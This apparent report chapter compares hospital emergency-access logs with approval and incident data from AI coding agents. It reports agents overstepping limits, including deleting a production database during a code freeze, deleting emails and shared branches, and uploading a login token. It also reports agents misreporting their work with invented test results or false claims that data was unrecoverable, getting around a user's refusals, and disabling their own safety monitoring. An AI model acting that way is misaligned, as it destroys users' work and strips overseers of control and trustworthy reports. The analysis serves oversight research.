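The voluntary checks in Sydney suggest a less burdensome arrangement, in which a developer who is unsure about a command asks a colleague about that specific doubt. This can supplement required approval for high-stakes actions but can't replace it, because a developer who sees nothing wrong won't ask.

The bribery game is relevant to choosing which colleague does the second check. Two developers waiting for the same release both have a reason to approve a risky change, even if neither is dishonest, while someone who would have to restore the database if the change failed has a reason to refuse it.

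## Hospital records of emergency access

Break-glass access involves no second person, and whether it is worth allowing depends partly on what share of its uses have a good reason. Logs from hospitals in Norway, Portugal and Argentina show that staff routinely went past access limits, but not how often they had a good reason. The newest log ends in June 2014, so the patterns of behavior are a better guide than the exact rates.

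### Three levels of access in Norway

Norwegian hospitals separate routine exceptions from emergencies. Hystad (2014), in *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal*, a master's thesis on access to electronic patient records, describes three levels:

1. Normal access is automatic. The software opens the record if, for example, the patient is staying at the user's unit or has an appointment there.
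2. Self-authorized access, which Norwegians call "actualization", is for legitimate needs that the rules missed. In DIPS, the record system from Norway's largest supplier, the user picks a reason from a list and can add a comment.
3. Emergency access is for real emergencies. In DIPS the user has to type a reason, and Norway's security code for the health sector tells hospitals to follow up every use as a deviation.

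Røstad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined logs from a hospital record system that made heavy use of exceptions to its normal access rules. They found the exceptions "too frequent and widespread to be considered exceptions". Nobody could audit the log for misuse because it was too large and too many of the recorded reasons were uninformative or chosen from a list. The informative reasons did show where the normal rules fell short.

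Hystad gives figures from Røstad's doctoral thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), for one month at eight hospitals in central Norway. Staff used self-authorized access 54,096 times, or for 17% of all record look-ups, and emergency access 67 times, or 0.07%. The two percentages must be of different totals, because 54,096 is 17% of about 318,000, while 67 is 0.07% of about 96,000. Perhaps both counts are of patients, and 0.07% is a share of patients while 17% is a share of look-ups. Staff would then have used self-authorized access for a little over half of some 96,000 patients. That would fit *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* (2021), which reports that about 45% of users in a Norwegian study opened roughly half of 100,000 patient records this way. Whether the counts are of uses or patients, self-authorized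 access was about 800 times as common as emergency access.

Hystad also obtained logs for August and September 2013 from Sørlandet Hospital, a trust in southern Norway with about 6,600 users. Staff made 33,577 exceptions in those two months.

| Reason that the user selected | Uses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Internal control or quality assurance | 10,031 | 30% |
| Inquiry from the patient's clinician | 6,733 | 20% |
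| Follow-up work | 4,844 | 14% |
| Document request from an authority, legal body or insurer | 4,375 | 13% |
| Inquiry from the patient | 3,091 | 9% |
| Other routine reasons | 4,323 | 13% |
| Emergency access | 180 | 0.5% |

Many of these exceptions look like office work. Secretaries averaged about 20 exceptions each over the two months, while senior doctors averaged fewer than eight. The 588 secretaries made roughly 11,700 exceptions, more than a third of the total. The automatic rules grant access based on a patient's treatment, so they can easily fail to cover a secretary answering an insurer's letter about someone who went home months ago.

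The labels may be inaccurate, though. Hystad surveyed a panel of users at the trust, and two of the three problems they ranked highest were that the list often lacked their real reason and that users could pick a wrong one. "Quality assurance" may therefore include many tasks that weren't on the list.

The number of overrides also depends on how much access the normal rules allow. The Sørlandet trust gave staff wider normal access than it had first intended, partly because they found exceptions cumbersome. Widening normal access can lower a hospital's override count without changing who reads which records.

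### A warning on genetic reports in Portugal

A 2005 Portuguese law allows only staff who specialize in genetics to see patients' genetic information. In May 2009, São João Hospital in Porto began enforcing it with a break-glass window. When users outside the authorized group tried to open a genetic report, they saw a warning about the law and the possible consequences, and had to give a reason before continuing. Ferreira, Farinha and colleagues (2013), in *Log analysis of human computer interactions regarding Break The Glass accesses*, compared the logs from before and after the window was introduced.

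In the 18 months before the warning, users outside the group opened genetic reports 842 times, or 84% of all accesses. In the 44 months afterward, they tried to open the reports 5,608 times, going ahead in 3,071 cases (55%) and giving up in 2,537 (45%).

Ferreira and colleagues wonder why attempts rose so much. Growth in the number of reports could explain nearly all of the increase. Attempts by outsiders rose from about 47 to 127 a month, while the number of reports in the system rose from 2,875 to 7,774, both by a factor of 2.7. So the warning doesn't seem to have discouraged people from trying, but some of them stopped at the warning window, and completed accesses per available report fell by about 45%. The calculation is rough because the number of reports kept changing within each period and there was no comparison hospital.

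Even the 45% may overstate how many people the warning turned away. Someone who closes the window and tries again adds one abandoned attempt and one completed access to the log. Of the users who gave up, 93% closed the browser instead of clicking the button for declining, and some may have taken the warning for a fault. The three people who broke the glass most often also gave up a lot:

| User | Attempts | Went ahead | Gave up | Usual reason |
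|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 236 | 137 | 99 | Urgency (134 times) |
| B | 259 | 131 | 128 | "I belong or should belong to the authorised group" (131 times) |
| C | 167 | 126 | 41 | Typed that they had ordered the test (124 times) |

Each of them kept to one reason for almost four years. The log would look the same whether User B was a specialist whom the hospital forgot to put on the list or someone who discovered in the first week which option worked.

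Across all users, the stated reason was urgency for 40% of completed accesses and membership of the group for 27%. For the other 33%, users typed an explanation. Just over half of the typed explanations (525 of 1,008) came from people who said they were the patient's doctor and had requested the test. Another 116 mentioned studies of thrombophilia, a clotting disorder, and 56 mentioned pregnancy or infertility. Six were blank, although the system was supposed to require a reason.

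The figure for urgency is much higher than at Sørlandet in Norway, where emergencies made up 0.5% of exceptions. Genetic reports are unlikely to be so much more urgent than other records, and the menus offer a simpler explanation. In Porto, users had two ready-made reasons to choose from. One was "urgency", and the other was that they belonged to a group, which contradicted the message the software had just displayed. In Norway, users who claimed an emergency had to type an explanation and could expect a follow-up, but they could also choose from a dozen routine reasons that involved neither. The number of "emergencies" in a log therefore depends heavily on which other reasons users could select.

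### Three million reasons in Buenos Aires

Hospital Italiano de Buenos Aires studied how its staff used records, then tried to write access rules that covered ordinary work so that staff would rarely have to give a reason. An outpatient doctor could open a patient's record without giving one if the patient had visited in the past 180 days or had an appointment. Emergency doctors and nurses could open the records of patients in their care, ward nurses could open those of patients on the ward, and pharmacists could open any record. Everyone else saw a window with a list of reasons and a box for typing another.

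*Validating the Access to an Electronic Health Record* (Alassia, Benítez and colleagues, 2015) analyzed the first year, from July 2013 to June 2014. The rules covered 85% of the 20.5 million accesses. The other 15%, about 3 million, needed a reason.

Users typed their own reason about a million times, and 52% of those entries were nonsense or acronyms that nobody could interpret with confidence. Much of the rest came from kinds of work that the rules had missed. Nutrition staff accounted for 19% of the typed reasons, referrals for 12% and billing for 12%. The hospital added these kinds of work to the rules for the next phase, much as Ardagna and colleagues recommend.

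Over the year, users typed far fewer reasons and increasingly chose "patient under my care" from the menu, which opened the record in two clicks. Alassia and colleagues compare this to alert fatigue. New residents start each June or July, so some of the early typed reasons may have come from residents who didn't know the menu yet. Users in Porto also typed almost 60% fewer reasons in 2012 than in the two previous years, and Ferreira and colleagues could not explain the drop.

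If fatigue is the cause, the log becomes less informative as staff get used to the window. When a dietitian types "nutrition", the hospital can tell which access rule needs fixing. Once the dietitian learns to click "patient under my care" instead, the missing rule is harder to find.

### Snooping or badly fitting rules

Hospital staff could be overriding limits this often because many of them are snooping, or because the rules block access they need for their work. A hospital would tighten access in the first case and widen it in the second.

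Most of the evidence suggests that emergency access is common because access rules fit the work badly. Nearly half of users in the Norwegian study relied on self-authorized access, and the common reasons at Sørlandet and Buenos Aires describe routine jobs such as billing, which few people would use as a pretext for snooping. Magnussen and Stavik's master's thesis, *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems*, also found that Norwegian hospital staff used emergency access features extensively in everyday work. In a 2008 survey of 395 Norwegian doctors, medical secretaries and radiographers, which Hystad cites, 26.5% said that missing access had prevented them from doing a task. *Workarounds to Computer Access*, which draws on interviews with medical staff and time spent shadowing clinicians, found that getting around computer security was the norm and that colleagues often taught it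 as correct practice. It covers security rules in general, so it supports the idea of poor fit but provides little evidence about break-glass windows in particular.

Some hospital staff also snoop in patient records. In the same 2008 survey, 17.6% of respondents admitted that they had at least once read a patient's record out of curiosity or for another reason they couldn't defend. In a later survey of 264 staff at Oslo University Hospital, 13.6% admitted this. In interviews at a Swedish university hospital, 40 of 41 people said that colleagues did it. The Portuguese log may also include attempted snooping, because some of the users who gave up at the warning may never have needed the report.

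However, these surveys count people who have ever snooped, while the logs count accesses. If 17.6% of Sørlandet's users had each used an exception to snoop once during the two months that Hystad examined, there would have been about 1,160 improper accesses. That would be a serious problem for the patients, but only 3.4% of the exceptions in the log. Staff also don't always need an exception to snoop. In the Oslo survey, 52% of respondents agreed at least slightly that they could open confidential information about patients they had no responsibility for.

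Badly fitting rules probably cause most overrides, and an unknown but probably small share are snooping. The routine overrides make the snooping harder to find. If a secretary overrides the limit 20 times in two months for good reasons, a twenty-first override to look up a neighbor won't stand out.

Access can also be justified without being urgent. The argument for break-glass access is that refusal could cause harm, but making a billing clerk wait an hour causes very little. If the labels at Sørlandet are even roughly right, most exceptions there could have waited for a colleague's approval, although a call from another clinician about a patient might not have. Since it would be unreasonable to hold up 33,000 of them, the better remedy is an ordinary rule that covers the work and leaves the emergency route for the few cases that need it. Similarly, when a user keeps approving one kind of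 request from an agent, that is a reason to examine the standing rule. It may justify changing "ask" to "allow", but first someone has to check that the approvals were deliberate.

### Why the log can't settle the question

A break-glass window means that the software has found no registered link between the user and the patient. A dietitian whom the access rules overlooked and an employee curious about a neighbor can leave identical log entries, including the stated reason, "patient under my care".

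The stated reason is the only part of the record that could separate needed access from snooping, and nobody verified it in these studies. Alassia and colleagues point out that any user could choose any option. At Rikshospitalet in Oslo, self-authorized access made up about 15% of the documents that staff opened. A project that Hystad cites found that a third of the heaviest users there did not choose their reason consciously. So a reviewer can't reliably infer snooping from a false reason or need from a plausible one. Ferreira and colleagues ask who, if anyone, was checking the reasons in Porto.

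Logs are even less informative about accesses that didn't happen. If a doctor gave up at the Portuguese warning, the log shows an abandoned attempt whether the doctor was idly curious or went on to treat a patient without a relevant test result. The second case is plausible. In the 2008 Norwegian survey, 5% of respondents said they had at least once left information unread that they should have read, because the system would record the look-up.

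Other hospital records can fill some of these gaps. *Explanation-Based Auditing* (Fabbri and LeFevre, 2011) proposes that software explain each access by linking the log to other data, such as the patient's appointments. According to *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection* (2026), these explanations could account for more than 94% of accesses. That leaves far fewer for a person to examine, but an explained access can still be improper, as when a nurse on the right ward opens a chart out of curiosity. An unexplained access may only mean that nobody entered the referral. The 94% figure covers all accesses, most of them presumably routine, so it can't serve as an estimate for overrides.

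Linking records in this way matters more for AI agents. A language model asked for a reason will write a fluent one every time, so an auditor wouldn't find the gibberish that exposed careless users in Buenos Aires. The reason is useful evidence only if someone can compare it with a record the agent didn't write, such as the user's original request or the ticket for the job.

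## Approvals and incidents in deployed AI agents

Hospital logs record the exceptions that staff make. Companies that make coding agents can record much more, including each approval prompt, the user's answer and what the agent did next. They have published only summaries of this data, usually in posts about features that replace the prompts, but the summaries cover far more people than any experiment.

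### How often users approve

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts, and by August it was reporting 97%. Refusals had more than halved, from 7% to 3%, and Anthropic doesn't say why. Users may have become less attentive, or newer models may have proposed fewer bad actions. Growing use of standing rules is a less likely cause, because "allow" rules mostly remove requests that the user would have approved anyway, which would tend to lower the approval rate.

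Users reject 39% of the plans an agent proposes, 13 times the rate for individual actions. Anthropic suggests that people scrutinize plans more, and they probably do, but a plan also contains many decisions, and a user may reject it because of any one of them. If a plan contained 16 independent decisions and the user had a 3% chance of objecting to each, they would reject 39% of plans without scrutinizing them more. Rejecting a plan also takes little effort and may only be a request to change part of it.

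Users seem to focus on what to do more than how to do it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and uses a model to classify who made each decision. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. The planning stage is therefore a natural time to settle an agent's scope, but a plan can't reveal problems that come up later. A plan for the PocketOS job, for example, would probably not have mentioned the key that the agent found along the way.

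### Why a high approval rate doesn't prove rubber-stamping

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful. A perfect reviewer refuses only those 10 and approves 99.9%. A fairly good reviewer who refuses eight of the harmful requests and 292 harmless ones approves 97%. A reviewer who refuses 300 requests at random also approves 97%, but will probably stop none of the harmful ones.

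OpenAI's automated reviewer for Codex examines every request and still approves nearly all of them. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that it approved 99.1% of real requests to act outside the agent's confined workspace and refused 90.3% of synthetic cases in which the agent went too far. The 99.1% could be too high because it appears to come from requests that users had already approved. But the reviewer also approved about 99% of requests (713 of 720) in an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's own use.

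Claude Code users refuse quite often by that standard, but the comparison is loose because the two products require approval for different actions. The experiment in which paid testers caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands is better evidence of rubber-stamping. Production logs can't provide a catch rate until someone labels the harmful requests.

### Rules and modes that remove the prompt

The 97% covers only the actions that produced a prompt, and many users have arranged to see fewer of them. Anthropic published these figures in August:

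| Way of avoiding prompts | Share |
|---|---|
| Command-line users who had written an "allow" rule for shell commands | 49.5% of users |
| Had ever used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command | 62% of users |
| Started in bypass mode | 25% of interactive sessions |

Many of the rules are very broad. Anthropic says that 5% allow any shell command, and another 43% allow every command for a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can delete files or send data anywhere. Anthropic's wording leaves unclear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those who wrote rules. If they are of all users, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote one that allows practically everything. If they are only of those who wrote rules, about a quarter of users have such a rule.

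Other companies have noticed the same habit. Trębacz and colleagues found that "a sizable minority" of users inside OpenAI let Codex run any command that began with "python". One settings file always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with the checks off. Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* also reports overly broad rules, including some for commands that look harmless. Cursor decided to confine the agent's commands and cut off their network access instead of building very detailed rules.

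A low number of approval prompts is as ambiguous as a low number of hospital overrides, because a blanket rule can remove the prompts without reducing the risky activity.

Confining an agent to a workspace can reduce approval prompts while still limiting what the agent can do. In OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the workspace and needed no approval. Under manual approval, each of the other 720 would have interrupted a user. The automated reviewer refused seven of them. The agent found a safer way to continue after four refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. A person may well read three requests more carefully than 720, although OpenAI did not measure this. The reviewer does not check actions inside the workspace, so confinement works best where the user can restore files damaged there.

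### Autonomy and experience

People give agents more freedom as they use them more. Anthropic research published in February 2026 found that new Claude Code users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. These experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic attributes this to beginners approving each step, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

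Growing trust is only one possible reason. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reproduces Anthropic's report, notes that Claude Code asked for manual approval by default. Some users may have been switching to a setting they had wanted from the start. People who reach 750 sessions are also a selected group and may have been more permissive than other users all along.

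Users often correct agents outside the approval prompt. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, found that users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, but pushed back after about 46% of prompts, usually by asking for a correction once the agent had finished. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns. An approval rate alone therefore understates how much users supervise. But most of this supervision comes after the action, so it can fix badly written code but can't reverse actions such as sending an email.

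Intervening mid-task also gets harder as the agent takes more actions per instruction. In Anthropic's 400,000 sessions, a typical prompt from a novice led to about five actions, and one from an expert led to about 12. Expertise meant knowledge of the task, not familiarity with Claude Code. An expert is better placed to notice a mistake but has more actions to watch.

### What developers say about their own approvals

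Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. To another question, 70% answered that they paid close attention to permissions. The answers therefore depend on the wording of the question, and people tend to overstate how careful they are.

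About 77% of respondents said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% said they looked harder at unexpected requests. This selectivity is a sensible use of limited attention, and it could make extra routine prompts less damaging than in the earlier fatigue model. But it works only if the prompt shows whether the request is risky, and a prompt to run a script often doesn't.

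Salerno and colleagues also conclude from the interviews that a product should not treat repeated approval as a stable preference. One participant was concerned about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests. Another often approved requests without much thought when rushing to deliver something. Software that turned a user's last 50 approvals into a standing rule might permanently authorize actions the user had approved out of fatigue.

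*From Delegation to Action Approval* tested whether developers who review an agent's code carefully are also careful when approving its actions. Of its 203 respondents, 64% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading secrets to 36% for using the internet or outside services. Among developers who carefully reviewed most of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type without close review, compared with 67% of the others, and the difference was not statistically significant. A company therefore can't assume that developers who review code carefully will also review an agent's actions carefully.

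Developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to look less closely at the requests they still received. Those who inspected the exact changes to the code were more careful about four of the seven types of request, including destructive commands. These are correlations among volunteers, so they don't show that teaching people to inspect changes would make them better approvers. Only 20% of respondents said they logged or audited what their agents did, so many commands approved without close review probably get no later review either.

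### Actions within permission but outside the task

In the same survey, 51% of developers said they stepped in because an agent had changed more than they asked, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Agents may therefore exceed their instructions more often than they attempt something obviously dangerous, although the percentages count developers, not events.

An agent can overreach without breaking any access rule when its permissions cover more than its task. One interviewee in Salerno and colleagues' study gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it also changed others. Another gave an agent full permission and found that it had created extra files and edited the project's introductory document.

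Anthropic's internal incident log contains more serious examples. One agent that was asked to "clean up old branches" deleted branches (separate lines of work) from the shared copy of the code, although the user may have meant only those on their own machine. In other cases, an agent uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster, or tried to change the structure of a production database. Anthropic describes these agents as overeager because they took initiative the user had not intended.

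An automated reviewer can make the same mistake about permission. Anthropic examined the real overeager actions its reviewer had missed and found that the reviewer had usually identified the danger but then accepted something the user said as consent. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history.

Refusals can be just as ambiguous. One of Salerno's interviewees refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued using another method. The interviewee could not tell whether the new method respected the limit. A user who refuses a command may object only to that command or to its result. Salerno and colleagues suggest letting users say which, and the difference matters when the agent can reach the same result in many ways.

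### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Usage data might also show whether manual approval prevents harm. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had opted in to data use. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and, separately, from 0 to 10 on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a production database.

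Harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested, rated at a severity of 7 or more, occurred in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Manually approved sessions had the higher rate at every severity level Anthropic tested. This is the most direct evidence from real use, and it challenges the assumption that human approval makes an agent safer.

Users chose their own mode, though, so the comparison is not randomized, and some choose manual approval when the work is dangerous. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who uses auto mode for most work but turns it off when a session touches production infrastructure, so he can check each action himself. Anthropic recommends the same practice. If many users follow it, manual sessions will contain more chances to damage a live database, even if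 people review actions better than the model would.

Comparing only flagged sessions can also mislead. Suppose people ran 100,000 sessions in each mode, and 63 in each mode contained serious unrequested harm. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates among flagged sessions would be 6.3% and 2.4%. The rates would differ only because the systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode. That could happen if auto mode sessions were longer or if blocked attempts triggered flags. Anthropic reports neither the number of sessions nor how often its systems flagged each mode.

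People may not have reviewed every harmful action in a manual session. Manual mode keeps very broad "allow" rules active, while auto mode suspends them. Some of the harm may therefore have come from actions that ran without a prompt under a rule allowing any Python command. If so, the comparison would support tightening the rules more than it would support replacing people with a model.

Some differences could favor manual mode in the comparison. For example, auto mode sessions tend to run longer without interruption, which gives the agent more time to do harm. The direction of the overall bias is therefore unclear. The tester experiment is better evidence on catch rates because people and the model judged the same commands, but the flagged sessions involved real work and real damage.

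Anthropic could have run a stronger test. In August it made auto mode the default on some subscription plans and left it optional on others. Comparing serious harm per 1,000 sessions before and after the change, on both sets of plans, would have removed much of the effect of users choosing their own mode. Giving the new default to a random half of accounts first would have been even better.

### 290 reports of damaged and leaked files

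Companies' usage data can miss harm that nobody flags, and public complaints provide a different sample. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* collected 290 reports from February 2024 to March 2026, mostly from the pages where users report software faults. They cover 13 products, led by Claude Code with 97 reports and Codex with 61. Of the 290 reports, 158 describe confirmed harm by an agent, 49 demonstrate an attack, and 83 describe a weakness without demonstrating harm.

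The researchers labelled causes in three groups, and one report could have several:

- The software around the model contributed to 218 reports, for example because a rule blocked one command but not another with the same effect.
- The model contributed to 168, for example by pursuing the wrong goal or going beyond the task.
- User review contributed to 105. In 80 of these the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative.

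The 80 reports with automatic approval make up 28% of the total. Judging whether bypassing checks adds risk requires comparing that share with how often people bypass them. In mid-2026, a quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions started in bypass mode. If the other products were similar, 28% is about the share one would expect if bypassing made no difference. The match is rough, since the reports are older and some describe no incident. These figures can't establish that bypassing is safe or how dangerous it is.

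The reports are more useful for showing what happens after a mistake. Among the cases of harm or demonstrated attack with a known outcome, 40% were unrecoverable, 31% were easy to recover from and 29% took substantial effort to recover from. People may be more likely to report permanent losses, so the true unrecoverable share is probably lower. Still, many users evidently had no working backup, so an approval gate was their last protection.

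Agents' own accounts of incidents were also unreliable. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as though nothing had gone wrong, and in another 11% it gave a false account, such as invented test results. Most users noticed the damage immediately, but 10% noticed only later and 8% remained unaware. A reliable record therefore has to come from outside the agent, and the agent must not be able to change it. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that agents running on its models had weakened its internal safety monitoring during tasks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

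### Incidents and their missing controls

In July 2025, an agent from the coding-tools company Replit deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives while the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing the agent. According to Fortune (2025), this happened during a "code and action freeze" that should have prevented any change to live systems, and the agent had explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval. The agent could still run the commands, so the freeze was evidently an instruction that the software did not enforce.

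The agent later wrote an apology saying it had panicked, but a model's explanation of its own behavior is weak evidence of the cause. The agent also told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, which he then did. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* quotes Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, saying that the company had backups and a one-click restore. Users need to get recovery information from the system that holds the backups rather than from the agent that caused the loss.

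Replit responded by separating development databases from production ones, improving its restore function and working on a mode in which the agent can only plan. With separate databases, the same mistake would have destroyed test data instead of production data, even if nobody had caught it at an approval prompt. But separation works only if the credentials are also separate, which they were not at PocketOS.

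Summer Yue's email agent, described earlier, deleted messages after she had told it to wait for her approval. That instruction existed only in the conversation. An "ask" rule enforced by the software would have held each deletion until she approved it.

Yue's experience was not unusual among people who report problems. In 56 of the 290 reports, the model did not follow the user's instructions. It ignored them in 38 reports, and in 28 they had dropped out of its working memory during a long session (some reports fall in both groups). Better models may ignore fewer instructions, but they still can't follow instructions that have dropped out of working memory.

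One Cursor user in the same collection turned off delete protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. The user had a good reason for the override, but the override also allowed every later deletion. A permission limited to the duplicate files, or one that ended with the cleanup, would have let the agent finish the job without leaving the rest of the project unprotected afterward.

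## Evidence on auditing after the fact

The case for break-glass access depends on someone reviewing its use afterwards. In 2014 Norway's Auditor General, Riksrevisjonen, examined the largest hospital trust in each of the country's four health regions. All four trusts logged who opened which record but reviewed very little of what they logged.

### A hundred million look-ups a year

Riksrevisjonen's *Styring og kontroll av tilgang til helseopplysninger i elektroniske pasientjournaler* draws on the trusts' procedures, their answers to written questions, and auditors' observations of staff using the record systems in 16 departments. Staff at Oslo University Hospital alone made more than 100 million look-ups a year. The trusts described their own checks and reported how many breaches of procedure they had recorded.

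| Hospital trust | Checks of the log | Recorded breaches, 2011–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Oslo | Twice a year for high-profile patients, and when a patient was suspicious | About 6–15 |
| Bergen | Monthly for emergency access, otherwise sporadic | 159 |
| St. Olavs, Trondheim | About ten a year, by its own estimate | 5 |
| North Norway, Tromsø | 45 in three years | 22 |

Bergen's 159 breaches don't show that its staff behaved worse. Bergen may have looked harder for breaches or reported more of them, and the count includes any handling of health information that broke procedure, not just snooping.

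The hospital in Tromsø was supposed to check six patients' logs every quarter, or 24 a year, but did not always do so. If each of the 45 checks in three years had covered 1,000 look-ups, a single improper look-up at a hospital as busy as Oslo's would have had about one chance in 6,700 of being examined.

All four trusts told the auditors that their methods were unsuited to finding snooping, and St. Olavs said the cases it had found began with a specific suspicion or a patient's tip. Most of the 16 departments didn't know how to get the logs. Riksrevisjonen concluded that it would be close to chance whether a hospital discovered snooping at all. Helsetilsynet, the national health supervisor, made the same complaint in *Elektronisk pasientjournal og taushetsplikt*: with millions of look-ups and few people to check them, staff who snooped ran little risk of being caught.

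A rough comparison suggests how much the trusts missed. In the Oslo survey mentioned earlier, 13.6% of respondents admitted snooping at least once. If that rate held for all of the hospital's roughly 20,000 employees, about 2,700 had snooped at some point, yet the hospital recorded at most 15 breaches of any kind in three years. The survey covers whole careers rather than three years, but that can't account for most of the gap.

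The penalties could be severe. In Tromsø, the 22 recorded breaches led to two dismissals and nine written warnings. But a severe penalty deters little if hardly anyone expects to face it. Kuo, Talley and Cheng (2019), in *Deterrence approach on the compliance with electronic medical records privacy policy*, surveyed 303 staff at a Taiwanese hospital and found that both the severity and the certainty of punishment predicted whether staff said they would follow the privacy policy. The survey measured intentions, and only in units that agreed to take part, so it is weak evidence about whether staff would open a neighbor's record out of curiosity.

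### What the log could not prove

More checks would not have solved every problem the auditors found. When staff authorized their own access, the software in all four trusts accepted any word or character as a reason. The ready-made reasons also fitted the work poorly, as they did in the hospital logs described earlier, so an auditor who opened the log would often have found nothing useful.

In Tromsø, one person's override also opened the record to other staff across physical and mental health care for 24 hours. They could read it through normal access without giving a reason. An auditor who reviewed only the overrides would have seen one entry and missed the other staff who read the record.

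The name in the log could be wrong too. In three of the four Oslo departments, staff said that colleagues had borrowed each other's usernames and passwords. A wrong name can matter in court. More than 50 people are on trial in Finland over snooping at Oulu University Hospital, and according to *Näin OYSin urkinnasta syytetyt selittivät toimiaan oikeudessa* (Kemppainen, 2026), defendants testified that staff there commonly left their logins open. Defendants have an obvious reason to say so, but the Oslo staff, who were not accused of anything, described a similar habit.

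When an AI agent works under a developer's account and has no identity of its own, an auditor can't tell from the account name whether the developer or the agent took any given action. If a table was deleted, for example, the developer or any of several agents using the account could have done it.

### Searching for unusual look-ups

Oslo University Hospital had already tried a better method, pattern recognition, before the auditors arrived. Helge Grimnes, who led the project, describes it in a presentation, *Mønstergjenkjenningsprosjektet ved Oslo universitetssykehus*. The hospital had three ways to find improper access. Random checks found it only by luck, and complaints from patients who had seen their own log rarely led to anything. Checks on the records of famous patients worked best but didn't cover other patients.

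The pilot used software to score about 7.3 million look-ups from the second half of 2011. It counted repeated look-ups of one patient by the same employee within an hour as one. The software combined the log with the patient's referrals and hospital stays and with the employee's job and department. Several things raised the score:

- the patient was a colleague
- the employee's department rarely dealt with patients from that department
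- the look-up fell outside the expected period of treatment
- the employee wrote nothing in the record afterwards
- the employee was looking at unusually many patients at the time

A statistical score can avoid some false alarms that a fixed rule would raise. Grimnes gives the hypothetical example of a geriatrics specialist who opens a child's record. A rule based on departments would flag this, but if children with a certain condition regularly need that specialist's advice, the look-up is common and the software gives it a low score.

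The project team showed 33 look-ups to the heads of clinics, who followed up on 29 of them, leading to at least one written warning. This is promising, but Grimnes notes that not all 29 were unauthorized and doesn't report how many were, so the 88% follow-up rate is not an accuracy rate. The presentation also doesn't estimate how much snooping the software missed. SAS Institute, which supplied the analysis software, was part of the project group.

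The scoring shares a blind spot with explanation-based auditing: a curious nurse on the patient's own ward looks like every other nurse there.

Even an accurate detector produces an unmanageable number of false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose that one in 10,000 look-ups is improper at a hospital of Oslo's size, or 10,000 out of 100 million a year. Software that flagged 95% of the improper look-ups and only 1% of the proper ones would catch 9,500 violations and raise about a million false alarms. Fewer than one flag in 100 would be right. Reviewing the flags at five minutes each would take about 50 people working full time.

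Explaining the ordinary look-ups first reduces the number left to review, but still leaves too many for people to check. If explanation-based auditing accounted for 94% of Oslo's 100 million look-ups, 6 million would remain. A hospital has to rank these and review only the top of the list, as the pilot did when it presented about one look-up in 220,000. The software covers the whole log, but reviewers see almost none of it, so the result depends on how well the ranking separates snooping from unusual but legitimate work.

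Hospitals can also use the log to learn what normal access looks like and write better rules. Paulett (2009) built software to do this and used it to model Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. The thesis, *A Framework for the Automatic Discovery of Policy from Healthcare Access Logs*, argues that auditing tools work poorly in hospitals because nobody has a feasible way to write the policies the tools are supposed to enforce. Better rules would also shorten the list a reviewer has to read.

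### Twelve years from pilot to procedure

The Oslo project recommended making the method a permanent control, and by September 2013 a national project was starting up. When the Auditor General (Riksrevisjonen) followed up in *Dokument 3:2 (2016–2017)*, the health ministry still had no agreed schedule for the national system. Riksrevisjonen judged it too early to say whether any of the promised measures would improve privacy, and closed the case.

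*Statistisk logganalyse* (Grimnes, 2022) reports that a project to introduce statistical log analysis was under way in August 2022 in the south-eastern region, which includes Oslo. The region's security plan, Helse Sør-Øst's *Regional handlingsplan for arbeidet med informasjonssikkerhet* (2024), describes the findings of the 2014 audit as mostly dealt with, but lists checking the logs as one of two areas that still need improvement. The region had decided in February 2024 to build its own system, with a target of 2025.

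By November 2025 the method had reached written procedure at Sørlandet Hospital, the source of the 2013 exception log discussed earlier. Hovind (2025), in *Loggføring av aktivitet og kontroll av logger*, sets out the steps:

1. Software scores every look-up from the past 24 months.
2. A log controller examines the high scores by hand.
3. If a look-up still seems unusual, the employee's own clinic decides whether it was lawful.

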